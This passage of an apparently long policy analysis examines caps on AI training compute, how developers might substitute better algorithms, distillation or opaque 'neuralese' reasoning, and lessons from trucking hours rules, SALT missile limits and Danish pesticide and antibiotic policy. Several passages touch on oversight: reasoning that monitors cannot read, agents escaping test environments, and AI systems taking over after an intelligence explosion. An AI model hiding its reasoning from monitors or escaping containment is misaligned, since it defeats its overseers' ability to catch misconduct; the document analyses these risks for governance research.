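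In the November 2025 version of the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Developers would need approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, but could do smaller runs freely. The earlier example, a model with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens of text, would use six times the limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model known for its low cost, would use about four times the limit.

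Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think setting it too high could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models. They accept that the treaty would mean giving up useful capabilities and the American lead, and would impose costs on industry. They also expect better algorithms to make models trained at the limit more capable over time, which is one reason the treaty bans some research as well as large training runs.

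Anthony Aguirre would set the limit a thousand times higher. Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, the technical part of an essay he published with the Future of Life Institute in 2025, propose 10²⁷ FLOP for training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second for running a model. An H100, one of Nvidia's main AI chips, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, so the running limit equals about 100,000 H100s at full speed. Those chips would reach the training limit in just under four months. A developer whose system stays under both limits but is highly autonomous, general and intelligent would still need government approval of its safety plan before training. Before deployment, the developer would also need a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

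Limits on training compute and limits on running compute push developers towards different techniques. A developer that cannot train a larger model can let a smaller one write out longer reasoning, so a training cap may encourage a technique that is fairly easy to oversee. A tight cap on running compute would discourage long written reasoning and favour designs that reason without writing. Aguirre's running limit is too loose to have this effect on an ordinary model, since it would let the 100-billion-parameter model write about 500 million tokens per second.

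### How much compute it takes to invent a better algorithm

The most obvious replacement for compute is a better algorithm. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of about three each year. If that continued under a cap, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would fit under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about two years. But researchers find better algorithms by running experiments, which also use compute, so a cap might slow the improvement.

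Barnett, who also helped write the MIRI treaty, investigated how much compute it took to develop 36 pretraining innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading open models, or in their predecessors. For each innovation, he added up the FLOP for every model the researchers trained for the paper that introduced it, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the speed of their hardware. The transformer, for example, took about 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no FLOP, because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation and nobody had to train a whole model to check the result. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. ZeRO, which spreads training across many chips, took hardware about as fast as 50 H100s.

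Barnett then checked how many of the innovations would have been possible under a compute cap. Limiting total FLOP to the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would limiting hardware to eight H100s. He concluded that caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically.

His estimates could be wrong in either direction. The papers leave out failed experiments and much of the later work to confirm that a method still helps in large models, so development took more compute than he counted. But the researchers had plenty of compute and little reason to save it. Under a cap, they would probably have run smaller experiments and stopped unpromising ones sooner. The list also excludes closed developers' unpublished methods and everything after pretraining, including reinforcement learning.

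The FLOP used for innovations that needed significant compute also grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If the trends continue to 2028, Barnett expects a median requirement of 10²⁴ FLOP and hardware equal to about 1,000 H100s, and caps at those levels might slow research by then. However, his figures are totals for all the experiments behind an innovation, whereas the treaty's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP applies to a single training run, so a developer could do a great deal of research in smaller runs without breaking it.

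### Why some algorithms need scale to pay off

Barnett counts every innovation equally, but some are worth far more than others. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, separate advances by how their benefit changes with scale. A compute-independent advance gives a similar gain in small and large training runs. A compute-dependent advance gives a large gain in big runs but little in small ones, where it may even make the model worse. The researchers measure the gain by comparing the compute needed to reach the same performance:

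compute-equivalent gain = compute without the advance ÷ compute with the advance

In the researchers' experiments with small language models, combining three compute-independent advances gave a gain of about 3.5. They used published results to estimate a gain of 20 to 50 for the transformer. For instance, the best earlier model for translating English into French took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a basic transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a gain of about 23. Josephson (2025), one of the researchers, suggests in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative gain, though this is a rough judgement. The team's test model had about 165 million parameters, and they classified advances partly by reading the literature.

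Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the dependence on scale more directly in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained transformers and LSTMs, the older design that transformers replaced, at a range of sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. The researchers then extrapolated to the compute that notable models used in 2023 and reconstructed a total efficiency gain of 3,360 times. The switch to transformers contributed a factor of 352, a better division of compute between model size and training data contributed 3.7, and everything else contributed only about 2.6. On a logarithmic scale, which suits gains that multiply, the first two changes account for 88 percent of the total. But the largest transformer in these scaling experiments had about 29 million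 parameters, so the 2023 figures are extrapolated far beyond the sizes tested.

These results are compatible with Barnett's, because inventing a method can take much less compute than benefiting from it. The inventors of the transformer used hardware less than a tenth as fast as one H100, but the method's largest gains came in far bigger models. A cap on run size might therefore do little to stop developers from inventing the next such method, but much more to limit what they gain from it. Developers would also keep every method they already have.

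Tom Davidson, of the research group Forethought, has questioned whether researchers need large experiments to find compute-dependent advances. According to Josephson, Davidson argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though few organisations can afford the largest runs. Josephson replies that "small" experiments at leading developers now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. If Josephson is right, a regulator who wants to slow algorithmic research has to limit medium-sized experiments as well as the largest training runs.

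### Whether researchers can replace experiments

A developer short of compute could also hire more researchers, or use AI systems as researchers, to choose its experiments more carefully. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated how well this works from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their basic equation is

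ln(K/H) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where K is research compute, H is the number of staff, w is their wage and r is the price of compute. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute, a developer raises its compute per employee by about σ percent. A σ above 1 means that labour and compute replace each other fairly easily, and a σ near zero means that extra researchers are of little use without extra compute.

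Whitfill and Wu's estimate was 2.58 when they assumed that total research compute matters. When they assumed instead that researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, it was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The data are too limited to show which assumption is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute.

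In the second version, a cap on the size of training runs would help a developer look for better algorithms, unless the regulator also limited compute for research. This is because what matters in that version is research compute divided by the compute of the largest model. Suppose a developer has enough research compute for 10 experiments at full size. If a cap makes its largest model a tenth of the size, the same compute is enough for 100 experiments at the new full size.

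A limit on total compute would have a broader effect. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats a shortage of compute for experiments, for running AI researchers or for training as a possible bottleneck. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) projects that if compute grew as slowly as OpenAI's own spending forecasts implied, AI that succeeds at month-long tasks half the time would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The projection is illustrative, and developers might respond differently to a legal limit than to a slowdown in spending.

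### What DeepSeek did under export controls

US export controls are closer to a real test of capping compute. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China, but not to American developers. The final training run of DeepSeek-V3 took 2.788 million chip hours on H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia had weakened for export. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose performance Sanderson and colleagues judge comparable or worse, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about eleven times as many.

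This comparison is rough. Llama uses all of its 405 billion parameters for every token, while DeepSeek-V3 uses only a small part of its 671 billion at a time, a design called a mixture of experts. DeepSeek also did some of its arithmetic with less precise numbers, which lets a chip perform more operations in an hour, so the same number of chip hours can represent different amounts of compute. The training data differed as well. Llama 3.1 came out about five months earlier, and if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, that gap alone would account for a factor of about 1.6. The figures cover only the final training runs, not earlier experiments and failed attempts, and some observers doubt that DeepSeek's numbers are reliable.

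The comparison also cannot show that the controls caused the savings. Google had developed large mixtures of experts without a chip shortage, and a cheaper model is useful to any developer. To isolate the effect of the controls, a researcher would need to know what DeepSeek would have built with as many chips as it wanted. Its chief executive has said that the problem was the chip bans and never money, which suggests that the company would have used more compute if it could have bought it.

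The DeepSeek case shows that a developer with restricted access to chips can come close to the leaders. Researchers disagree about what it implies for future controls. Barnett thinks rival countries already have enough hardware to keep improving their algorithms at the same rate. Josephson points out that DeepSeek's most valuable methods were compute-dependent, and he expects controls to slow the discovery and testing of major advances without stopping progress. Josephson's view fits the evidence on scale better, but the DeepSeek case alone is not enough to decide between them.

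Under export controls, DeepSeek could learn from research published by competitors with far more compute, and it had to keep up with them to win customers. If every developer were under the same cap, there would be less research to copy and less pressure to catch up.

### Copying a stronger model

A developer can also benefit from someone else's compute by distilling a stronger model (training its own model on the stronger model's outputs). The new model may take much less compute to train than its capabilities suggest, so a cap that counts only the developer's own training run would miss most of the compute behind it.

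Keep the Future Human would count the compute used to train a larger model toward the total for a smaller model trained on its outputs. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train a large model and 3 × 10²⁶ to train a smaller one on its outputs. Each run is under Aguirre's limit of 10²⁷, but the smaller model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷, which exceeds the limit. This rule is harder to apply when the larger model belongs to a rival, because the developer copying it may not know how much compute it took to train.

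It is also unclear how much capability a developer can gain through distillation. AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of research questions that followed the group's 2026 plan for slowing AI, calls for better ways to put an upper bound on this gain. Without such a bound, a regulator cannot tell how much a given cap would restrain developers who distil. A cap that makes distillation more common also gives the leading developers another reason to adopt opaque designs, because hidden reasoning makes a model harder to distil.

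### Whether the replacements are more hazardous

These studies measured efficiency, mostly by how well models predict text. None measured whether AI became more dangerous when developers replaced compute with something else. A regulator can conclude from them that developers can partly get around a cap, but not that developers will use riskier techniques to do it.

Many of the replacements are harmless in themselves. The nine innovations on Barnett's list that needed almost no FLOP include faster ways of doing the same mathematical operations. A model that uses them gives essentially the same answers and is no harder to inspect. Dividing compute better between model size and data doesn't hide anything from overseers either. But these methods can increase the danger indirectly by letting a developer build a more capable model under the same cap.

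Other replacements are more worrying, especially opaque reasoning and lighter monitoring of agents. A cap probably tempts developers more to adopt opaque reasoning than to cut safety research. Giving up all safety research would free only about 6 percent of Anthropic's AI research compute. Kahn reports far larger savings for looped designs, although the two figures measure different things.

Automated AI R&D is also hazardous, and its appeal to developers depends on what the regulator caps. Automated researchers need compute, so a cap on total compute forces a developer to divide its allowance between them, its experiments and its customers. If the regulator caps only the size of training runs, the developer can run as many automated researchers as it can afford.

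Davidson argues in Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* that increasing capability through compute is probably safer than through software. With enough compute, a developer can run a very large model that writes out its reasoning, instead of a smaller one that reasons in neuralese. This is plausible, but larger models are not necessarily readable, and OpenAI's researchers expect models to become less readable as they scale. A more direct test would be to train two models to the same capability, one with more compute and one with more efficient methods, and compare how often monitors catch misconduct in each.

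### Letting compute grow and restraining algorithms

Unlike advocates of compute caps, the AI Futures Project would let compute keep growing and have governments restrain improvements in algorithms. Its *AI 2040: Plan A*, which Axios' *First look* (2026) reported on 9 July, proposes an agreement between the United States and China to delay superintelligence until 2040. Companies could research new algorithms but would have to publish them, and a consortium of countries would decide which ones were too dangerous to use.

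The main argument for this arrangement is that algorithms are hard to contain. They are information, so a secret project can copy a better one at once, which it can't do with a data centre. Companies would also have less reason to race for new algorithms if they had to share them. The AI Futures Project would encourage algorithms that work well only at large scale, because these help legal projects with many chips and are of little use to a secret project with few.

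The danger is that the extra compute would remain if the agreement collapsed. Forethought calculates from the plan's assumptions that total compute would grow about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. Davidson assumes that each tenfold increase in compute would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, about five times faster. On these assumptions, an explosion that would have taken a year without the plan would take about two weeks if the agreement failed in 2033, and less than a day if it failed in 2040.

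These figures depend heavily on the assumed effect of compute. The AI Futures Project estimates that a tenfold cut in research compute would slow an intelligence explosion by a factor of six, with an 80 percent interval of 3.5 to 8. If the same factors apply to increases, a hundredfold increase in compute would shorten a one-year explosion to between six days and a month. Even a month would leave governments very little time to respond, if software can drive such an explosion at all.

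Davidson tentatively leans towards the reverse policy, at least at first, of holding compute fixed and letting capability grow slowly through software. He argues that a government that finds software too risky can add data centres later, whereas one that has allowed a huge build-up of compute will find it very hard to destroy. He acknowledges that software is more likely to leak to secret projects and that developers would need neuralese sooner. The AI Futures Project is also unsure about its own plan. It lists as an open question how much a limit on large experiments would slow software progress, and says that governments may need to limit total compute if that limit doesn't work.

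A different objection applies to both policies. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes takes seriously the possibility that a small team could build superintelligence with very little compute by finding a new kind of algorithm. He expects the breakthrough to come from people who work with toy models and publish what they find. Tens of thousands of people or groups might then be able to use the method. In that case, neither a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP nor close supervision of a few large companies would be enough.

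The usual reply is that most progress so far has depended on scale. A commenter in *AI 2040 Plan A* (2026) puts the share at about 90 percent, close to Gundlach and colleagues' figure of 88. Another reply, in *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A* (2026), is that sudden architectural improvements that need far less compute than the leaders use have been rare. Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made many years earlier, though he lists a few overlooked inventions, such as wheels on suitcases.

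Judging by the historical record, Byrnes's scenario looks unlikely in any given year, but that record is weaker evidence than the 88 percent figure makes it seem. Gundlach and colleagues studied methods that developers adopted while compute was growing quickly, and developers with plenty of compute tend to choose methods that make good use of it. Barnett expects strict caps to shift research towards methods that need less compute. A cap could therefore make a discovery like the one Byrnes fears somewhat more likely, and Plan A's publication rule would spread it to everyone as soon as a company reported it.

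## What happened when other industries had an input capped

Governments have also limited inputs, such as working hours, in other industries. There too, people usually respond by substitution, replacing the limited input with something the rule doesn't cover. For a few of these limits, there are figures for both what the rule reduced and what replaced it.

### Truck drivers' hours

American trucking is the closest of these cases to a compute cap because it combines a quota with payment for output. To prevent crashes caused by tiredness, a long-distance driver may drive for at most 11 hours within a 14-hour working day. But *Pay and Working Conditions in the Long-Distance Truck and Bus Industries* (National Academies, 2024) explains that nearly all long-distance drivers who haul full truckloads are paid by the mile or by the load. Most of them earn nothing while they wait at a loading dock,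 even though waiting uses up part of their 14 hours.

Suppose a driver who earns 60 cents a mile writes 11 hours in a paper logbook but actually drives for 12, covering 720 miles at an average of 60 miles per hour. If the driver really stopped after 11 hours, they would cover 660 miles and earn $36 less a day. They could make up the difference by averaging about 65.5 miles per hour.

Truck drivers used to falsify paper logbooks easily and often. From 18 December 2017, the US Department of Transportation required nearly all carriers to install electronic logging devices, which use engine data to record when a truck is moving. The 11-hour driving limit stayed the same but became much harder to evade. The department had estimated that the devices would prevent 1,844 crashes and 26 deaths a year.

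In *Unintended responses to IT‐enabled monitoring*, Scott, Balthrop and Miller (2021) examined what happened instead, using four million roadside inspections and every crash in the federal records between January 2017 and September 2018. Many of the largest carriers had installed the devices years earlier, so the mandate changed little for them. According to a summary by the University of Arkansas, where Balthrop works, the researchers used eight of these carriers as a comparison group. They measured the change at small carriers and subtracted the change at the large ones to remove the effect of anything that influenced both groups equally, such as bad weather.

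Hours violations fell by 43 percent at carriers with a single truck, while unsafe-driving violations, which include speeding, following too closely and frequent lane changes, rose by 26 percent. *Did the ELD Mandate Reduce Accidents?*, an earlier MHL News article by the same researchers, gives the unadjusted counts. Unsafe-driving violations by independent owner-operators rose 43 percent, from an average of 248 a week in the first eight months of 2017 to 356 in the same months of 2018. The increase was 19 percent at carriers with two to six trucks and 6.5 percent at large carriers.

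Owner-operators also had 11.6 percent more crashes per week, while large carriers had slightly fewer. After adjusting for freight volume and the numbers of inspections and registered carriers, Scott and colleagues concluded only that small carriers' crashes did not fall relative to large carriers', and may have risen.

The crash result is weaker than the result on violations. Crashes have many causes, and federal investigators held the driver of the passenger vehicle mainly responsible in more than half of those between trucks and passenger vehicles. Balthrop considers violations a less noisy measure. Lockridge (2022), in *ELD Mandate*, quotes him on drivers' incentive to rush when a dashboard device shows 20 minutes left.

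Small carriers also differ from large ones in ways the comparison may not control for. In earlier years, owner-operators were especially likely to break the hours rules when freight prices were high. If prices were unusually high in 2018, small carriers had a reason to hurry that was unrelated to the devices.

Steve Bryan, who runs the data firm Vigillo, found the opposite trend in speeding. He told the trade magazine CCJ that speeding violations across the industry had fallen dramatically between the eight months before strict enforcement began on 1 April 2018 and the eight months after. He thought this was because many carriers had bought logging devices as part of larger systems that also report a truck's speed to the office. He did not dispute the finding on crashes.

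The studies may disagree partly because they covered different drivers. Bryan counted the whole industry, including drivers for big fleets, who have managers who can see the truck's speed. Owner-operators don't. This can't be the whole explanation, because Scott and colleagues found slightly more unsafe driving at large carriers too. Their method is better suited to isolating the mandate's effect, because Bryan had no comparison group, his two periods covered different seasons, and the devices were already compulsory for more than three months of his "before" period.

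According to FreightWaves' *DOT*, the Department of Transportation told Congress that hours violations had fallen but that it could not isolate the effect on safety, partly because pandemic exemptions and new hours rules came soon afterward. The share of drivers with speeding violations rose from 4.45 percent in 2018 to 5.07 percent in 2023, but there was no comparison group, so the increase could have many causes.

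Truck drivers who work an hour less but speed to make up for it could easily be less safe. In a federal study of truck crashes published in 2006, investigators noted fatigue in 13 percent of cases and driving too fast for the conditions in 23 percent. These factors didn't necessarily cause the crashes, but the figures give no reason to assume that speeding while rested is safer than driving tired at a normal speed.

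Scott and colleagues suggested more flexible hours rules to help small carriers that lose time at loading docks. The government changed the rules in 2020, but Cullen (2023), in *FMCSA*, reports that the changes had not reduced hours violations and had no significant effect on crashes.

### What happened when drivers' pay changed

If pay by the mile makes drivers rush, changing their pay might work better than enforcing limits on their hours. The best-known evidence comes from J.B. Hunt, one of the largest American carriers, which raised its drivers' pay by an average of 39 percent in February 1997. The economist Michael Belzer and colleagues found about 50 percent fewer crashes in the 13 months after the raise took effect than in the 13 months before the company announced it. Land Line, a magazine for truck drivers, reports that severe crashes fell by 75 percent and driver turnover halved.

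J.B. Hunt also changed whom it employed. It used to hire and train beginners, who crash more in their first year, but the higher pay attracted experienced drivers. It screened applicants carefully and said it would keep only the safest of its existing staff. Those changes would probably have reduced crashes even if the higher pay had not changed how anyone drove.

Rodríguez, Targa and Belzer (2006), in *Pay Incentives and Truck Driver Safety*, dealt with part of this problem. They controlled for drivers' experience and found that crashes also became less frequent among drivers who had worked at the company before the raise and stayed on, which makes it more plausible that pay itself had an effect. But the study covered only one company and had no comparison group, and the National Academies' committee found no convincing evidence in this research that pay affects safety.

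In theory, a higher rate per mile could lead drivers to work either less or more. A driver who wants a certain income reaches it sooner and can go home. Belzer and a co-author estimated from survey data that drivers on the highest rates work about 60 hours a week, and that drivers earning 18 percent less per mile would work about 70. But each extra mile also pays more, which is a reason to keep driving. *Compensation and crash incidence*, a study of what carriers offer new drivers, found that higher mileage rates went with more crashes at some carriers and fewer at others, depending on starting pay. It also found that better benefits went with fewer crashes. Benefits such as health insurance don't usually grow with each mile, so they give drivers no reason to hurry, though better-managed carriers may simply offer more of them.

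Hourly pay would remove the reward for distance. In a survey from the late 1990s, drivers on hourly pay were about 10 percent less likely to have had a crash than drivers on mileage pay. But the difference may not be due to pay, because hourly drivers more often have regular local routes and sleep at home, and nobody has randomly assigned long-distance drivers to hourly or mileage pay.

The effect of pay may also depend on the state of the market. A study of more than 40,000 carriers, summarised in Bowling Green State University's *Higher truck driver pay is linked to safer roads* (2026), found that higher pay was less strongly linked to fewer crashes when drivers had few other job options or carriers' costs were rising. A regulator can reasonably conclude from these studies that what pay depends on matters as well as the amount, but none is strong enough to predict how many crashes a particular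 change to pay would prevent.

### Missiles and warheads

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to an input limit on nuclear weapons in May 1972, at the end of the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I). They promised to build no new silos for intercontinental missiles, and they capped the number of missile submarines and launch tubes. The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* notes that the agreement did not cover bombers or limit warheads.

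Each government wanted its missiles to destroy targets, or to deter the other side by threatening to. Multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs) now let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target, so one silo could do the work of several. *Easing The Tensions*, a history of the period, calls the failure to limit MIRVs a loophole and says the two arsenals grew by 12,000 warheads over the next decade.

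The freeze can explain very little of the American part of that growth. The United States had kept the same number of missiles since 1967, with 1,054 on land and 656 on submarines. FAS's *SALT 1* describes a "vigorous" programme to fit them with multiple warheads while the talks continued. The first successful tests came before the talks opened in late 1969. The American government therefore chose to put more warheads on each missile while it was still free to build more missiles.

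The Soviet Union, by contrast, was adding about 200 land-based missiles a year, and the freeze stopped it. That gave it more reason to put extra warheads on the missiles it had, so the freeze may well have encouraged the Soviet multiple-warhead programme. But Soviet leaders would have wanted multiple warheads without any agreement, because they had to respond to an American lead of about five years in the technology. Nobody can say how many of the later warheads resulted from the freeze.

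The growth in warheads also doesn't show that the freeze made the arms race worse. Suppose a country would have built 1,500 missiles without a freeze but has 1,000 under one, and in either case goes from one warhead per missile to three. Under the freeze, its arsenal triples from 1,000 warheads to 3,000, but that is still fewer than the 4,500 it would have had otherwise. The freeze would increase the total only if it led the country to put more than 4.5 warheads on each missile.

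The SALT negotiators knew about multiple warheads but did not limit them. *SALT Treaties*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes this to a delay of about a year before the talks began, during which the American tests succeeded. By then, a limit would have taken away the United States' lead. Leading AI developers would have a similar motive to keep their best techniques out of an agreement, even if they were happy to accept a cap on compute.

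NTI's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks* explains that the agreement also let both sides replace old missiles with better ones, as long as the dimensions of the silos grew by no more than 10 to 15 percent. A silo that is 15 percent wider and 15 percent deeper has 52 percent more volume, so it mattered considerably whether the wording allowed a country to enlarge both dimensions at once.

The next treaty, SALT II, did limit the substitute, allowing each side at most 820 land-based missiles with multiple warheads, according to EBSCO's *SALT I and SALT II treaties*. Once a country had tested a type of missile with multiple warheads, every missile of that type counted as having them, so nobody had to look inside each one. The two governments signed it in 1979, seven years after the freeze, but the United States never ratified it.

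### Denmark's pesticide tax

Denmark has taxed pesticides since 1996. The tax was at first a share of the price, so farmers paid more tax on expensive products than on cheap ones, regardless of how poisonous they were. In 2013 the government based the tax on each product's "load", a score for its danger to human health, its toxicity to wildlife, and how it persists and spreads in the environment. The average tax rate rose by 125 percent, and the most harmful products became much more expensive than the rest. The government aimed to cut the total load by 40 percent from its 2011 level by 2015.

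This was a payment rule, not a cap, but it raised the same substitution problem. Farmers earn money from the crop, so they still had to control weeds, insects and fungi. Limiting only the weight of pesticide could have done harm, because farmers could have met the limit by replacing fairly harmless products used in large quantities, such as oils, with small amounts of something much more toxic.

Farmers stockpile pesticides before a tax on them starts or rises, which raises sales beforehand and lowers them afterwards, so comparing the two exaggerates the tax's effect. Danish farmers bought 29 percent less pesticide in 2013 than in 2012, according to AgroPages' *Danish farmers using less pesticide in 2013* (2015). But they had stocked up before the tax rose, as the environment minister acknowledged when she announced the figures, and were using up what they had. Farmers in France, Norway and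 Sweden also stocked up before new or higher taxes.

Nielsen's *The Danish pesticide tax* compares pesticide sales with what farmers actually sprayed in the first years of the new tax. The pesticide load fell by 40 percent based on sales, which would have met the target, but the load per hectare fell by only 15 percent based on spraying.

A longer evaluation, *Evaluering af den omlagte pesticidafgift* (Nielsen, Pedersen and colleagues, 2020), used the spraying records that farmers must report electronically to follow 1,900 randomly chosen farms of at least 30 hectares from 2012 to 2017. The load per hectare fell by 16 percent, from 2.37 to 1.98 units. Treatment frequency, roughly the number of standard doses a field receives in a year, rose by 16 percent. Farmers were spraying more but with less harmful products, and the average load of a standard dose fell by about 28 percent. The researchers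 had expected that the milder products might be less effective and need more frequent use.

The load fell on 62 percent of the farms and rose on 37 percent. Farms that grew a lot of winter wheat or potatoes reduced it more than others but still had some of the highest loads. Advisers kept recommending certain weedkillers for winter cereals after the tax made the products much more expensive, because they considered effectiveness and the risk of resistant weeds as well as price.

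Nielsen and colleagues could not observe what Danish farmers would have done without the new tax, and they call their conclusion cautious. But their survey of almost 600 farmers supports it. About 46 percent said they had substantially changed which products they used, mainly because of prices, and another 18 percent had changed products for other reasons. 24 percent said price changes had led them to use lower doses. The tax probably reduced the harm, but by much less than the sales figures suggested and less than the government wanted.

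### Antibiotics for livestock

For decades, European farmers gave antibiotics to sick animals and fed small doses to healthy ones to make them grow faster. Both uses encourage resistant bacteria. Denmark ended the growth-promoting use by the end of 1999, and the European Union banned it from January 2006. Vets could still prescribe the drugs to treat disease, so farmers had an obvious way to keep buying them.

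After Denmark banned antibiotic growth promoters, more piglets had diarrhoea after weaning, and vets prescribed more antibiotics to treat it. But total antibiotic use in Danish livestock in 2001 was still only about half of its 1994 peak, and resistance to several of the growth promoters fell sharply in bacteria from pigs and chickens. The ban removed far more antibiotics than the extra prescriptions added, because older pigs and chickens grew almost as well without growth promoters.

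Denmark added a limit on total antibiotic use in 2010. Under its Yellow Card scheme, pig farms that use too many doses per animal receive a warning and then closer supervision at their own expense. Antibiotic use in pigs fell by roughly a quarter in the first two years. However, counting every dose equally gives farmers no reason to avoid the drugs that doctors most need for people. Since 2016, the scheme has given those drugs more weight, much as the pesticide tax charges more for toxic products. Many pig farmers also fed piglets zinc oxide to prevent diarrhoea, until the European Union ended its medicinal use in 2022 because zinc builds up in the soil and may encourage antibiotic resistance.

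### When a limit reduces harm, and how AI differs

In trucking and arms control, the reward depended on two numbers multiplied together, and the rule limited only the first:

miles = hours × miles per hour

warheads = missiles × warheads per missile

A compute cap likewise limits the amount of compute but not what a developer gets out of each unit. Denmark's tax applied to the number of doses multiplied by the load of each dose, so farmers could use more doses and still reduce the total load, and on average they did. The ban on growth promoters limited only one use of antibiotics, but most farmers had little need to replace it.

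An input limit can therefore reduce harm if the replacement is less harmful than what it replaces, as with the milder pesticides, or if the replacement is too weak or too expensive to make up for everything the rule took away. The second condition is harder to meet in AI than in driving. A driver can't go twice as fast for long, so speed can replace only a small part of the lost hours. If algorithms keep improving at the rate Barnett cites, they can make up for a halving of compute in about eight months.

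The trucking study also had far more data than an AI regulator will have. Trucks of the kind used for long-distance freight are involved in about 3,000 fatal crashes a year in the United States and another 52,000 that injure people, so researchers could look for a change within months. An AI regulator can't wait for thousands of catastrophes, so it would have to count lesser events, such as agents escaping from their test environments, without knowing how well those events predict catastrophes.

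The logging mandate also mainly affected small, unsupervised operators, while a compute cap would mainly restrict a few of the largest companies. Those companies can afford to monitor themselves, as big fleets do, which is a reason to expect them to break the rule less. They would still have an incentive to adopt risky techniques that the rule permits.

The missile comparison fails mainly because a developer can copy a better algorithm at once, whereas each extra warhead took material, money and factory time. Warheads were also easier to observe from outside, because a country had to test its missiles in the open. A developer can test a new training method inside a data centre that looks the same as before.

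Denmark's government already had the data to score every pesticide, because companies must test their products for toxicity before they can sell them. No AI regulator has comparable data yet, and there is no agreed score for how much danger opaque reasoning or weak containment adds, so a government that taxed them as Denmark taxes pesticides would have to guess the rates. Pesticide damage also builds up field by field, so a 16 percent lower load is worth having even if some farms get worse. A lower average would be much less reassuring in AI if one developer's accident could harm everyone.

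## Limiting uses, techniques or risk instead of total compute

A cap on total compute does not limit how dangerously a developer uses its allowance. A government could instead limit what the compute is used for, which models and techniques a developer may use, or how much risk its work creates. Advocates call such policies "pacing", meaning deliberate control over how fast AI capabilities advance. Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what the word would mean in practice.

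In August 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of compute for particular uses, a limit on which models may do AI research, and a ceiling on assessed risk. The group drafted them in about a week and calls them tentative.

### Minimum shares of compute

Minimum shares would require a developer to use most of its compute for something other than building better models. The AI Futures Project suggests at least 70 percent for serving outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that the developer publishes. That would leave 5 percent for capability research, which includes training, experiments and running AI researchers. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so the group assumes that the 25 percent contributes as much to capability progress as another 5 percent for capability research would. The developer would therefore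 advance as if it used 10 percent of its compute for capability research.

Anthropic would have to more than double the share of its compute spending that goes to serving paying customers, which was at most 27 percent in the first half of 2026. Raising the share to 100 percent would amount to a pause, which the group proposes as a stopgap while the government prepares something better. Even then, a developer could generate training data in advance, and its staff could keep making existing models cheaper to run.

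The easiest response to the 70/25/5 split is to get capability progress out of the 95 units not assigned to capability research. A developer could sell model access to an outside company that generates training data and sends it back, or it could train on records of its customers' requests. The group would forbid both. The developer could also choose the safety projects that help capability most. If the 25 safety units produced 10 units' worth of capability progress instead of 5, the effective total for capability research would rise from 10 to 15.

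The group would discourage this by requiring developers to publish the research they do with safety compute. A developer that used its safety compute for capability research would then supply all the compute itself but share the results with its competitors. Publication wouldn't stop the progress itself, though. If three developers each published 5 units' worth of different capability advances, each could use up to 15 units' worth, which is more than the 5 the group assumes. A strict publication rule could also make the safety research less useful, because developers would be reluctant to use their secret production code in it. The group would therefore start with a safety share of about 5 percent, low enough to be harmless even if developers used it all for capability research, and let auditors approve exceptions to publication. It would raise the share to 25 percent once the arrangement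 worked.

Minimum shares discourage automated AI R&D, because AIs doing research would have to compete with training and experiments for the same 5 units. They don't discourage opaque reasoning and may encourage it. The developer would earn its revenue from the 70 customer units, and if a design with opaque reasoning needed half the compute per answer, those units could serve twice as many customers. The compute available for capability research also grows with the total, so a developer that doubled its data centres to 200 units could use 10 for that research.

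The group thinks the main weakness is timing. Giving up a constant share of compute adds most of the extra time while models are still fairly weak, but time is worth more later, when AI systems are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also points out that giving up even a large share could delay a developer less than expected, because each step up in capability takes multiplicatively more compute.

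A newer proposal, Larsen and Dean's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), has no separate minimums and would cap capability research at 15 percent of a developer's compute. They roughly estimate that a cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year, which they think is probably too little to prevent AI systems from taking over. They would count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety. This makes it harder to disguise capability research as safety work, but it also penalises safety research that happens to improve capabilities. Such research would use up part of the 15 percent, which a developer might prefer to use for capabilities alone.

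### Limits on which models may do research

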